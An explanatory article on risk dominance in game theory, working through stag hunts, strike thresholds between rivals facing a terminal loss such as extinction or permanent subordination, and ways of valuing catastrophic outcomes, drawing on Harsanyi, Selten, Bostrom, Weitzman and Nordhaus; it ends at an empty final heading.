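# Risk dominance when one outcome is terminal: how small chances of extinction or permanent subordination shape decisions

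## What risk dominance is and what makes a loss terminal

Risk dominance is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It applies when a game has more than one stable way to play and the players cannot be sure which one the others expect. The risk-dominant way is the safer bet under that uncertainty, but it can leave everyone worse off than the alternative. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out the idea in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). It matters most when one possible result is an irreversible loss, such as a people's extinction or permanent subjection to a rival. Two parties that both prefer peace may still arm against each other or strike first if there is even a small chance of such a loss.

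### Expected utility and best replies

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how one person should choose under uncertainty. Each possible outcome of an act gets a number, its utility, for how much the person prefers it. The act's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome, and the person should choose the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. The expected utility is therefore 5 for carrying the umbrella and 4 for leaving it, so the walker should take it.

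If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 8 for staying dry without it, and 2 for getting wet, the walker ranks the outcomes exactly as before, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4, against 4 for carrying it. The better choice therefore depends on how much worse the worst outcome is than the others, not only on the ranking. Arguments about catastrophes rest mostly on the size of that gap.

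Unlike rain, another player's choice may well depend on what that player expects of you. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected utility, given what that player believes the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the rest, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) explains that any advice to rational players must recommend a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise someone who knew the advice would have a reason to ignore it. But many games have several equilibria, and this requirement is not enough to determine which one to recommend.

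### The stag hunt

The simplest game with this trouble comes from a remark of Rousseau's about hunters who need each other to catch a deer, any of whom will run off after a passing hare. With van Damme's payoffs, and the row hunter's number first in each cell, it looks like this:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

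Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning it gives every player at least as much as the other equilibrium and gives at least one player more. Here, both get 4 instead of 2. But a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing.

Suppose a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag is then worth 4*p* and hunting hare is worth 2 + *p*. The two are equal at *p* = 2/3, so hunting stag is the better choice only if the hunter is more than two-thirds confident that the other will do the same. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from hunting stag and 2.5 from hunting hare. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply to such a fifty-fifty guess, which here is the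 one where both hunt hare.

For games where the players' payoffs differ, Harsanyi and Selten compared what each player would lose by deviating alone. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses is larger. In the stag hunt, each hunter would lose 1 by abandoning a joint stag hunt and 2 by abandoning a joint hare hunt. The products are therefore 1 for stag and 4 for hare, so hunting hare is risk-dominant.

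The stag hunt differs from the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, cooperation is a best reply to cooperation, and the obstacle is a lack of trust. Skyrms (2001) illustrates this in *The Stag Hunt* with a slightly different version in which a hare is always worth 3. In that version, a pessimist hunts hare, and so does someone who has no idea what the other player will do.

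Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that players who don't already trust each other cannot create trust by talking. In the table above, a hunter gains when the other hunts stag, whatever the first hunter plans to do. A stag hunter gets 4 instead of 0, and a hare hunter gets 3 instead of 2. Each hunter therefore has a reason to promise to hunt stag, so the promise carries no information. This argument depends on the payoffs. In Skyrms's version, a hare hunter gets 3 either way and has no motive to mislead the other. Van Damme's version better describes armed rivals, since a party that plans to attack does better when its victim is unprepared.

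Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first when the two criteria conflict, but conceded that their reasons were not compelling. Harsanyi reversed the order in 1995. One argument for doing so is that a fifty-fifty guess about an opponent need not be arbitrary. Hans Carlsson and van Damme derived it from a small uncertainty about payoffs. Suppose a joint hare hunt is worth *x* to each hunter, and hunting hare while the other hunts stag is worth *x* + 1. If *x* is above 3, hare is the better choice whatever the other does, and if *x* is below 0, stag is. Each hunter sees *x* with a slight error. A hunter who reads a value just under 3 has to allow that the other read one just over 3 and will certainly hunt hare, which makes hare the better choice at that reading too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower readings, and so on down, while a matching argument for stag works upwards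 from 0. The two arguments meet at 1.5, where a hunter considers the other equally likely to hunt stag or hare. In the table *x* is 2, and van Damme shows that both hunters will then hunt hare, even if they are almost certain that the stag is the better prize for both.

Hunting the stag is harder to justify when there are more hunters. If a share of the stag is worth 1, a hare is worth *x*, and a single absentee ruins the hunt, the same reasoning supports the stag only when *x* is below 1/*n* for *n* hunters. Two hunters will therefore pass up hares worth 0.4, while each of ten hunters will take a hare worth 0.11.

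Skyrms reports a similar result for large populations whose members adapt to each other and occasionally change strategy at random. When the random changes are rare, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. He finds that the population can avoid this outcome if individuals learn whom to hunt with, because the stag hunters then end up together. Two rival powers cannot choose their partner in this way.

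Risk dominance is easily confused with risk aversion, but it concerns doubt about what another player will do. A person is risk-averse about money if they would rather have a sum for certain than a gamble worth the same sum on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in a companion entry on rivals to expected utility, explains that expected utility theory equates this attitude with diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. The payoffs in the stag hunt are already utilities, so they reflect any dislike of gambles. A hunter with no caution beyond that still picks the hare if the other hunter seems equally likely to hunt stag or hare, because the hare's expected utility is 2.5 and the stag's is 2. If that hunter became certain that the other would hunt stag, they would hunt stag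 too, however timid they were.

### Losses with no way back

A terminal outcome leaves the party that suffers it with no further choices that matter. A hunter who comes home with nothing has not suffered a terminal loss, because he can hunt again tomorrow. Mathematicians call a terminal condition an absorbing state, which a random process can enter but never leave.

A loss is terminal when it leaves a party with no more decisions to make. The party then also loses everything it would otherwise have gone on to have. Even a terrible loss may not be terminal. A country that loses half its output in a war and then grows at 3 percent a year is back where it started in about 24 years, and good decisions shorten the recovery.

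A terminal outcome also removes the usual remedy for bad faith, which is later retaliation. Skyrms shows that repetition can make cooperation the better choice even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each round has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another, a player who always defects against a partner who retaliates has an expected total payoff of 7, compared with 7.5 for each of two players who cooperate until someone defects. This result depends on the partner being able to retaliate from the second round on. If the first defection would eliminate the partner or leave it helpless, the threat of punishment no longer gives the other player a reason to cooperate.

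In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) uses "terminal" in nearly this sense. He sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). An endurable risk may bring great destruction, but its victims can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal risk either annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their capacity to live the kind of life they want. His examples include a fatal car crash, a lifetime prison sentence, genocide and permanent enslavement. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

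That definition covers the two main cases of a terminal outcome, extinction and permanent subordination. Permanent subordination means survival under another party's control with no prospect of regaining self-government. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives a reason for including it. People who study worst cases are at least as concerned about some outcomes that humanity survives, such as an oppressive regime using advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and a definition based on extinction alone would miss them.

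Extinction is always final, but subordination is terminal only if it lasts, and as Greaves points out, an observer just after a takeover could not be certain that it would. If a subject people has a one-in-twenty chance of liberation in each decade, it waits two hundred years on average. Strictly speaking, that is not an absorbing state, but most people alive at the conquest would probably die before it ended. So two parties can agree on every fact about a threatened defeat and still disagree about whether it is terminal, and the one that thinks it is will fight harder to avoid it.

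*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's scheme for leaving genocide outside existential risk because the victims are one people, not the whole species. The definition does have this consequence, which is a real drawback for anyone ranking dangers to humanity. The criticism is weaker against the idea of a terminal outcome, because Bostrom himself calls genocide a local terminal risk and says that a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be endurable for humanity but possibly terminal for the groups it persecuted. Whether a loss is terminal depends on who suffers it, and a party deciding whether to strike is usually thinking of its own end.

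### Four meanings of "more weight"

People often say that a catastrophe deserves more weight than its probability suggests. This can mean four different things. Suppose a precaution would reduce utility by 5 units and prevent a catastrophe that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would reduce utility by 1,000. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 1 unit, so the precaution is not worth taking. Each of the four meanings gives a different way to reach the opposite verdict.

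1. The loss is larger in utility than it first seemed. If the catastrophe would really cost 10,000, perhaps because it is terminal and the first figure left out the future, the expected loss is 10 and the precaution pays. Diminishing marginal utility works in the same way, since losing the last of what one has costs more than losing the first. A terminal loss can be enormous in this sense without being infinite.
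2. The probability is higher in someone's mind than the evidence supports. A person who puts the chance at one in a hundred, because the danger is vivid or recently in the news, also arrives at an expected loss of 10. The arithmetic is sound and the input is wrong.
3. The decision rule gives the worst case more than its probability times its utility, as in prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, or risk-weighted expected utility, whose defenders consider it rational.
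4. The party runs the risk many times. Over a hundred independent exposures, a one-in-a-thousand chance adds up to about 9.5 percent, and the expected loss to about 95. A precaution that costs 5 once and covers all hundred is a bargain. One that costs 5 every time still is not.

Only the first and last meanings follow from expected utility. The second does not, because the theory takes a person's probabilities as given and does not correct false ones, and the third replaces the theory's rule for adding up outcomes. Someone who dismisses a precaution because people overrate small dangers has therefore addressed only the second meaning. Pointing to the size of the loss is not enough to defend the precaution either, since the defender still has to estimate the probability honestly.

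### Two parties that prefer peace

The same table can describe two rivals instead of two hunters. Each can restrain, which means leaving the other alone, or strike, which means acting first to disarm, disable or outrun the other. Both like mutual restraint best, as both hunters liked the stag, so neither wants to attack a rival that will stay quiet. This differs from what Bostrom calls crisis instability, where each side has an incentive to strike first whatever the other does. The table changes in one place. A party that restrains while the other strikes now suffers a terminal outcome, so its payoff is −100 instead of 0. It therefore needs to be about 99 percent sure of the other's restraint before restraint is the better choice, where two-thirds used to be enough. Its strike threshold, the probability of an attack above which striking first has the higher expected utility, is just under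 1 percent. This assumes that a party which strikes survives even if the other strikes too. If two strikes would ruin both sides as badly as a one-sided attack ruins its victim, striking first protects neither, and restraint is better at any probability of attack short of certainty. Where the assumption holds, two parties that want only to be safe can each find striking first the safer choice. Each also knows that the other faces the same calculation, which is itself a reason to put the chance of an attack above 1 percent.

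## Set up the game and find the strike threshold

The 1 percent figure for the two rivals comes from a short formula that works for any game with this structure. To use it, a party needs its own payoff for each of the four combinations of restraining and striking, and an estimate of how likely the other side is to strike. The other side's payoffs matter only as evidence for that estimate.

### Two differences and a formula

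Let *p* be the probability that the other side strikes. If the other side shows restraint, a party does better by showing restraint too. The gain from doing so, *G*, is the payoff from mutual restraint minus the payoff from striking a restrained opponent. If the other side strikes, a party does better by striking too. The gain from doing so, *A*, is the payoff from mutual striking minus the payoff from showing restraint while the other side strikes.

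Striking therefore costs *G* with probability 1 − *p* and saves *A* with probability *p*. It has the higher expected utility when

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, which is the same as *p* > *G*/(*G* + *A*).

The fraction on the right is the strike threshold. For the rivals with a payoff of −100, *G* is 4 − 3 = 1 and *A* is 2 + 100 = 102, so the threshold is 1/103.

The formula applies only if both differences are positive. If *G* is negative, the party would rather attack a peaceful neighbour than live beside it, and no reassurance will stop it. If *A* is negative, fighting is worse than accepting an attack without fighting back, and restraint is best whatever the other side does.

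Now suppose a player gets 10 if both sides show restraint, 8 for striking an opponent who shows restraint, −5 if both strike, and −*L* for showing restraint while the other strikes. Then *G* is 2 whatever the value of *L*, and *A* is *L* − 5.

| Loss *L* | *G* | *A* | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 20 | 2 | 15 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 995 | 0.2% |

If the loss *L* is 6, a party should show restraint even if it thinks an attack is as likely as not, but if *L* is 1,000, a one-in-four-hundred chance of attack is enough to make striking the better choice. Mutual striking becomes risk-dominant when *A* exceeds *G*, because the threshold then drops below one half. Here that happens once *L* passes 7, a loss not much worse than an ordinary war. Striking can therefore be risk-dominant without a terminal loss, but a terminal loss lowers the threshold so far that almost any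 doubt about the other party's restraint exceeds it.

The threshold does not depend on the overall value of peace. Suppose each party gets an extra 1,000 whenever the other restrains, so that mutual restraint is worth 1,010 and striking a restrained opponent is worth 1,008. *G* is still 2, so the threshold stays the same, because a party gets the bonus whether or not it strikes. Only benefits that a party's own attack would destroy, such as trade with the victim, raise the threshold. If mutual restraint were worth 110 and a successful attack still 8, the threshold at a loss of 1,000 would rise from 0.2 percent to about 9 percent.

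In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) call the same fraction the "basin of attraction" and find that people in laboratory stag hunts cooperate more often when it is larger.

### What each side would lose by deviating alone

Harsanyi and Selten compared the products of the two parties' deviation losses. A party loses *G* if it alone abandons mutual restraint, and *A* if it alone abandons mutual striking. When both parties have the same payoffs, the products are *G*² and *A*², so mutual striking is risk-dominant exactly when *A* is larger than *G*.

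When the payoffs differ, each party has its own threshold. Under Van Damme's equivalent test for such games, applied to the rivals, mutual striking is risk-dominant when the two thresholds add up to less than 100 percent. Suppose one party would lose 1,000 if the other struck first, and the other would lose only 6. Their thresholds are 0.2 and 67 percent, so mutual striking is risk-dominant, even though the less exposed party would hold back if the other were as likely to strike as not. The party that fears for its existence is the one whose payoffs need to change, because making the other party even safer would change the result only if its threshold rose above 99.8 percent.

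Harsanyi and Selten derived the rule of multiplying the losses, rather than adding them or taking the larger, from four axioms for two-by-two games. The comparison must always give a result, even if the result is a tie. A symmetric game in which the players prefer opposite equilibria must be a tie. Making an equilibrium more attractive to one player, with everything else unchanged, must count in its favour. Two games with the same best replies must get the same result. This last axiom is the most open to dispute because it makes the thresholds the only facts that count, so the extra 1,000 from the other side's restraint has to be irrelevant. Anyone who thinks that a large joint benefit from peace should affect what sensible parties expect of each other will reject the axiom, and therefore the rule.

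Harsanyi and Selten also described how players might reason their way to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In their account, an outsider knows a party's payoffs but not how likely that party thinks an attack is, so the outsider treats every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. With a loss of 20, the party's threshold is 12 percent. Since 88 percent of the possible values lie above it, the outsider expects the party to strike with a probability of 88 percent. A rival who reasons the same way strikes, because 88 percent exceeds its own threshold of 12 percent. With a loss of 6, the outsider's figure is 33 percent, below the threshold of 67 percent, and both parties restrain. This gives a party some reason for pessimism, but only if it has no other information. A party that has watched its rival for decades has a better estimate and should compare that with the threshold.

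### When striking can also end in ruin

The examples so far treat striking first as safe. A real first strike may fail, provoke retaliation or set off something that the attacker cannot control. So let *r* be the ruin probability for a party that strikes a restrained opponent, *q* its ruin probability if both strike, and *t* its ruin probability if it restrains while the other strikes. For now, mutual restraint carries no risk of ruin. Keep the payoffs of 10, 8 and −5, let a party that survives an attack without having struck also get −5, and subtract *L* whenever ruin occurs. Then

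*G* = 2 + *rL*, and *A* = (*t* − *q*)*L*,

and the strike threshold is (2 + *rL*)/(2 + (*r* + *t* − *q*)*L*). As *L* grows, the 2s stop mattering, *L* cancels, and the threshold approaches *r*/(*r* + *t* − *q*). With *t* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.5, the thresholds are as follows.

| Ruin probability *r* of a one-sided strike | *L* = 20 | *L* = 1,000 | *L* = 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.5% | 0.0005% | 0% |
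| 0.01 | 22% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 43% | 43% | 43% |

When a one-sided strike is perfectly safe, a larger loss keeps pushing the threshold towards zero. Otherwise the threshold settles at a fixed level, because a larger loss also makes a failed strike worse. Raising the loss from a thousand to a million barely changes the second row and doesn't change the third. A party can therefore often decide without working out exactly how bad ruin would be, or whether the loss is in some sense infinite.

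In the limit, the party chooses the action with the lower total probability of ruin. Restraint leads to ruin with probability *pt*, and striking leads to ruin with probability (1 − *p*)*r* + *pq*. If the party puts the chance of attack at 10 percent, restraint carries a 9 percent risk of ruin. If *r* is 0.01, striking carries a 5.9 percent risk, so it is the better choice. If *r* is 0.3, striking carries a 32 percent risk, more than triple that of restraint.

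A terminal loss therefore favours striking only if striking lowers the probability of ruin. In the extreme case already described, striking first protects neither side, so *q* equals *t* and the limit is 100 percent for any positive *r*.

Small errors in *r* can change the limit substantially. If the true value is 0.05 rather than 0.01, the limit is 11 percent rather than 2.4 percent. Planners who overrate their own weapons by four percentage points could therefore recommend a strike when their suspicion is less than a quarter of the level that would justify it. Anyone checking such a recommendation should examine the evidence that the strike would work as closely as the evidence that the rival is about to attack.

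Peace may also carry a probability of ruin, *s*, perhaps because of accidents or because the rival may grow stronger and attack later. In that case, *r* − *s* replaces *r* in the formula. With *r* at 0.01 and *s* at 0.005, the limit falls to 1.2 percent. If *s* is larger than *r*, a large enough loss makes striking better even against a rival that is certain not to attack today. Arguments for preventive war take this form. They are easy to rig by understating *r*, which has to cover everything that could ruin the attacker even after a victory, including enemies that the attack creates.

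### Why doubt can spread

A party that restrains itself only because it expects the other to do the same needs a reason for that expectation. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) showed that a small uncertainty about payoffs can remove that reason. In a global game, chance picks the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a slight error. For two players with two actions each, they proved that as the errors shrink towards zero, players who repeatedly eliminate dominated strategies must end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

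Like the hunters who misjudged the value of a hare, the rivals can misjudge a payoff, and their game shows how the size of the loss affects the result. In this example, the loss is 20, striking is again safe, and neither rival is sure what it would gain by striking a restrained opponent. The true payoff is 8, but each rival gets its own reading, which may be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. Before getting its reading, each considered a wide range of values equally likely.

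A party that reads more than 10 thinks a successful attack is better than peace, so it strikes whatever it expects the other to do. A party that reads 9.95 prefers peace by only 0.05, which puts its threshold at about 0.3 percent. If errors of every size are equally likely, there is a 28 percent chance that the other party read more than 10, so this party strikes too. A party that reads 9.9 must then expect the other to strike at any reading above 9.95. As with the hunters, the same reasoning applies to lower and lower readings until the threshold reaches 50 percent, at a payoff of −5. The true value of 8 is far above that, so both parties strike, although both are sure that peace is better. With a loss of 6, the reasoning stops at 9 and doesn't apply to a party that reads about 8.

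So aggression need not be advantageous in the true game, as long as the parties cannot jointly rule out a game in which it is. Shin, Rob and Morris (1995) generalized this condition in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*. An equilibrium is *p*-dominant if each player's action is a best reply whenever that player assigns at least probability *p* to the others playing their part. For two identical rivals, the strike threshold is the lowest *p* for which mutual striking is *p*-dominant. The paper shows that players must end up at an equilibrium when its lowest such *p* is below the "belief potential" of their situation, a measure of how readily doubts about other players' doubts build on each other. The lower the strike threshold, the less belief potential is needed for both rivals to strike.

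The effect of doubt also depends on whether the two sides' doubts are linked. In the example, both parties measure the same fact, so their readings move together. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) compares this with a hunt in which each hunter may separately come across a hare. Cooperation can survive a small chance of that, because one hunter's temptation is no evidence about another's. For the rivals, the equivalent is a small, independent chance that a coup brings a warlike faction to power on either side. Mutual restraint remains an equilibrium as long as that chance is below the strike threshold. Van Damme and Carlsson say that the right model depends on the context. Two states assessing the same new weapon are closer to the shared measurement. But a terminal loss makes peace hard to sustain under either model. Even with independent risks, the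 chance of a coup would have to stay below 12 percent for a loss of 20 and below 0.2 percent for a loss of 1,000.

Theories that select the same outcome for two parties can select different outcomes for three or more. In a hunt that needs all three hunters, where a share of the stag is worth 1, payoff uncertainty of this kind makes hare the right choice once a hare is worth more than 0.33. The threshold is 0.38 under Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance and 0.25 under a related theory by Werner Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen. If a hare is worth 0.35, the global game therefore selects the hare, while Harsanyi and Selten's criterion still selects the stag. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2003) extends the global-games result to any number of players and actions, for games in which a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the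 rest. A single outcome still survives, but which one can depend on fine details of the errors. A threshold calculated for two rivals is therefore unreliable for a contest among three.

### Why mistakes can settle on striking

The evolutionary argument needs much less reasoning from the players. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, model a finite population in which the more successful action spreads, while random changes of action, called mutations, keep occurring. Peyton Young published a similar model the same year, in which players respond to partial information about past play and occasionally make mistakes. In both models, rare mistakes favour the risk-dominant equilibrium of a two-by-two game, as they did among Skyrms's hunters.

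Suppose 100 parties each face all the others in every period and choose the best reply to what the others did in the previous period, and suppose the victim of a first strike loses 20. If everyone is restraining, 12 parties have to strike by mistake in the same period before striking becomes the best reply for the rest. If everyone is striking, 88 have to restrain by mistake in the same period before restraint becomes the best reply. When each mistake is improbable, 88 at once are far less likely than 12, so the population is much more likely to switch from restraint to striking than to switch back.

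It may rarely leave peace, though. If each party makes a mistake in 1 percent of periods, 12 simultaneous mistakes happen about once in two billion periods. *Coalitional stochastic stability* notes Glenn Ellison's finding that such switches can take an extremely long time, though they can come sooner when the population can move in small steps. A prediction about the very long run may then be of no use to anyone alive. But this reason to expect peace to last gets weaker as the loss grows. With a loss of 1,000, a single mistaken strike makes striking the best reply for everyone else, and in most periods at least one of 100 parties makes that mistake.

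The result also depends on mistakes in both directions being similarly likely. *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites a proof by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that, with suitably chosen mistake rates, any stable state can be the one that lasts. If an accidental attack were as improbable as eight accidental acts of restraint together, leaving peace would take the equivalent of 96 mistakes and returning to it only 88, so peace would last. Such an asymmetry is plausible because states guard their weapons more carefully than they guard against accidental restraint.

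A more basic difficulty is that these models require a party attacked in one period to survive into the next, with the same choices, and to have learned from the attack. A terminal outcome makes that impossible. The models suit customs among many traders or villages better than they suit two powers that may face the decision once.

### Which criterion comes first

Harsanyi and Selten would not have recommended mutual striking in any of these games, because they put payoff dominance first. They assumed that rational players can rely on each other to see a joint advantage and act on it. Their view is supported by Thomas Schelling's principle that players know when talking would lead them to the better equilibrium, and can therefore choose it without talking.

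Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* they describe a bet that pays you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. You both do best if you both accept. But someone who values each dollar equally should accept only if they are more than 90 percent sure the stranger will too, and Van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even after a conversation. Harsanyi and Selten accepted Aumann's point about talk, and concluded that anyone who wants rational players to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium has to build that choice into the definition of rationality.

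Even then, joint advantage may not protect everyone. In Van Damme's three-player example, the first player can take a safe option worth 1 to everyone or leave the decision to the other two. If those two keep to the agreed equilibrium, all three get 2. But once the decision is theirs, they can switch together to an outcome that gives each of them 3 and the first player nothing. A weak state that disarms because it is relying on a general settlement takes this risk.

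*A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) reversed the order and also changed the method. The new theory assigns every equilibrium a theoretical probability of emerging, based on the strength of each player's incentives to use each strategy, and selects the most probable one. It no longer favours an equilibrium for giving everyone a higher payoff. It also compares all the equilibria at once, whereas the earlier theory compared them in pairs, which can produce cycles in larger games.

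A party that accepts Harsanyi's earlier view, that every rational player should choose the better equilibrium, still has to consider whether its rival accepts it too. Suppose the party expects a rival who disagrees to strike. With a loss of 1,000 and a safe first strike, it should hold back only if it is more than 99.8 percent sure that its rival shares this view. If a first strike carries a 30 percent chance of ruin, as in the last row of the second table, the threshold falls to 57 percent.

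## Put a value on the terminal outcome

The strike threshold depends on *L*, the loss from ruin, which nobody can look up. A party can treat the loss as infinite, put survival ahead of everything else without giving it a number, or use a large finite figure. It can also keep a finite figure and change the rule that combines it with probabilities. Each choice commits the party to further judgments, some of which are hard to defend.

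### An infinite loss

People who say that nothing could justify risking extinction seem to mean that extinction is infinitely bad. Expected utility theory doesn't allow that. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the theory in 1944 from a few axioms about preferences, one of which is continuity. Suppose a party prefers peace to an ordinary war, and an ordinary war to ruin. Continuity requires that some gamble between peace and ruin be exactly as good as the ordinary war. If peace is worth 10, the war −5 and ruin −1,000, a gamble with about a 1.5 percent chance of ruin is as good as the war. If ruin is infinitely bad, no such gamble exists, because any chance of ruin makes the gamble infinitely worse than the war, and with no chance of ruin the gamble is just peace, which is better than the war.

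If ruin is infinitely bad, every option that risks it has the same expected utility, because an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. If restraint carries a 9 percent chance of ruin and striking carries 5.9 percent, both have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. Almost no real policy reduces the risk to exactly zero. So a party that calls ruin infinitely bad in order to take it as seriously as possible loses its reason to cut the risk from 90 percent to 1 percent.

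Philosophers know this fault from Pascal's Wager, the argument that anyone who gives God's existence any chance should believe, because heaven is infinitely good. *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, which defends the argument, describes an objection by Antony Duff and Alan Hájek. Someone could roll a die and believe only if it lands on six. That would give them a sixth of the believer's chance of an infinite reward, and a sixth of infinity is still infinity, so believing outright is no better than rolling the die.

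The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to avoid the ties that infinite values create. Some replace ordinary numbers with hyperreal or surreal ones, in which half of an infinite quantity is smaller than the whole. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, instead measures how good one option is compared with another, relative to a base point worse than both. The score is the first option's distance above the base point divided by the second's. With ruin as the base point and certain survival as the second option, an act with a 9 percent chance of ruin scores 0.91 and one with a 5.9 percent chance scores 0.941. The two acts no longer tie, and the party picks the one less likely to ruin it.

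### Survival before everything else

A party can reach the same conclusion without infinite numbers by ranking its aims lexically. It first compares the options' probabilities of ruin and considers anything else only to break a tie. This approach explicitly rejects the continuity axiom.

Under a lexical rule, the second aim would almost never affect the decision, because two policies nearly always differ slightly in their probability of ruin. A government that followed the rule would give up its people's entire prosperity to reduce the risk of ruin from 2 in a billion to 1 in a billion. It would also attack a peaceful neighbour on a one-in-a-billion suspicion if a first strike were perfectly safe.

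Bostrom's paper on existential risks proposes a related rule, maxipok, which tells people acting for humanity as a whole to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb and accepted that there are other moral aims, so it doesn't require people to sacrifice everything else for any reduction in risk, however small. But it treats all existential disasters alike, which matters when reducing the risk of one raises the risk of another.

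Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible result is least bad. Some chance of extinction remains whatever people do, so every act has the same worst possible result. Bostrom points out that people following maximin would therefore choose whichever act is best assuming that extinction is coming.

### A large finite loss

Continuity also lets a party find a finite figure by asking what chance of ruin it would accept to have peace instead of an ordinary war. If peace is worth 10 and war −5, and the answer is one in a thousand, then *L* is 14,990. A party that thinks this figure is too low would have to accept only a smaller chance. People make such trades with their own lives, and economists summarise them as the "value of a statistical life". Someone who needs an extra 1 percent of a year's consumption to accept a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death values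 a statistical life at 100 years of consumption.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that for some dangers the answer depends almost entirely on this figure. His measure of how much the future matters is the amount of consumption that people today would give up to provide one more certain unit of consumption later. Let *μ* be the average growth of consumption and *σ* its spread, both on a logarithmic scale. Let *η* be the degree of risk aversion and *δ* the rate at which people discount the future. If growth follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution and *σ* is known, the amount is

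exp(−*δ* − *ημ* + ½*η*²*σ*²),

which is finite. But nobody knows *σ*. People have to infer it from a limited number of observations, and few of those are of disasters. Averaging over the possible values of *σ* turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which looks much the same in the middle but has "fat tails", meaning that extreme results are far more likely. A fall of five standard units has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million under the normal distribution and about 1 in 3,700 under a Student-t with ten degrees of freedom. At ten units, the figures are less than 1 in 10²² and about 1 in 1.3 million.

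The probability of larger falls shrinks only as a power of their size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption to people left with almost nothing grows exponentially. The product of the two grows without limit, so people today should be willing to give up an infinite amount. No finite amount of additional data changes this result.

To get a usable number, Weitzman assumed that consumption cannot fall below a level at which people die, and derived that level from a figure like the value of a statistical life. With *η* at 2, a value of 100 years of consumption puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption, and a value of 1,000 years puts it at about 0.1 percent. His "dismal theorem" holds that as this value rises, the amount people should give up rises without limit. For humanity, the relevant figure is the value of civilisation or of life on Earth, which Weitzman admitted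 nobody knows even roughly.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that fat tails alone do not produce this result. In his simplified version, the probability density of very low consumption *c* is proportional to *c* raised to the power *k*, and utility falls towards minus infinity like −*c*^(1−*η*). Expected utility is finite whenever *k* + 2 is greater than *η*, so it is finite when *k* is 1.5 and *η* is 2.5, but not when *k* is 1 and *η* is 3.5. The theorem therefore needs very fat tails or very strong risk aversion, together with a utility function that has no lower bound. Nordhaus considers such a function unrealistic. A society that had one would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in ten to the millionth power. He also found that the tail of past consumption collapses was not fat enough for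 the theorem to apply.

Weitzman had already recognized that anyone can remove the infinity by putting a floor under utility or cutting off the tail. The result is then a very large number that depends on where they put the floor or the cut. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. In Nordhaus's example, a floor would stop the society from paying to prevent an asteroid impact at absurdly small probabilities, but the probability at which it should start paying would still depend on the floor.

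Nordhaus's other objection, that the theorem describes how bad the prospect is but includes no policies, matters more to someone choosing between two actions. If an asteroid could destroy everything and nothing could stop it, the expected loss might be infinite and still make no difference to any decision. Only the part of the risk that a choice changes should affect the choice. For the two rivals, the exact value of *L* matters most when one action is assumed to be perfectly safe, and a party should doubt that assumption before arguing about *L*.

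### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

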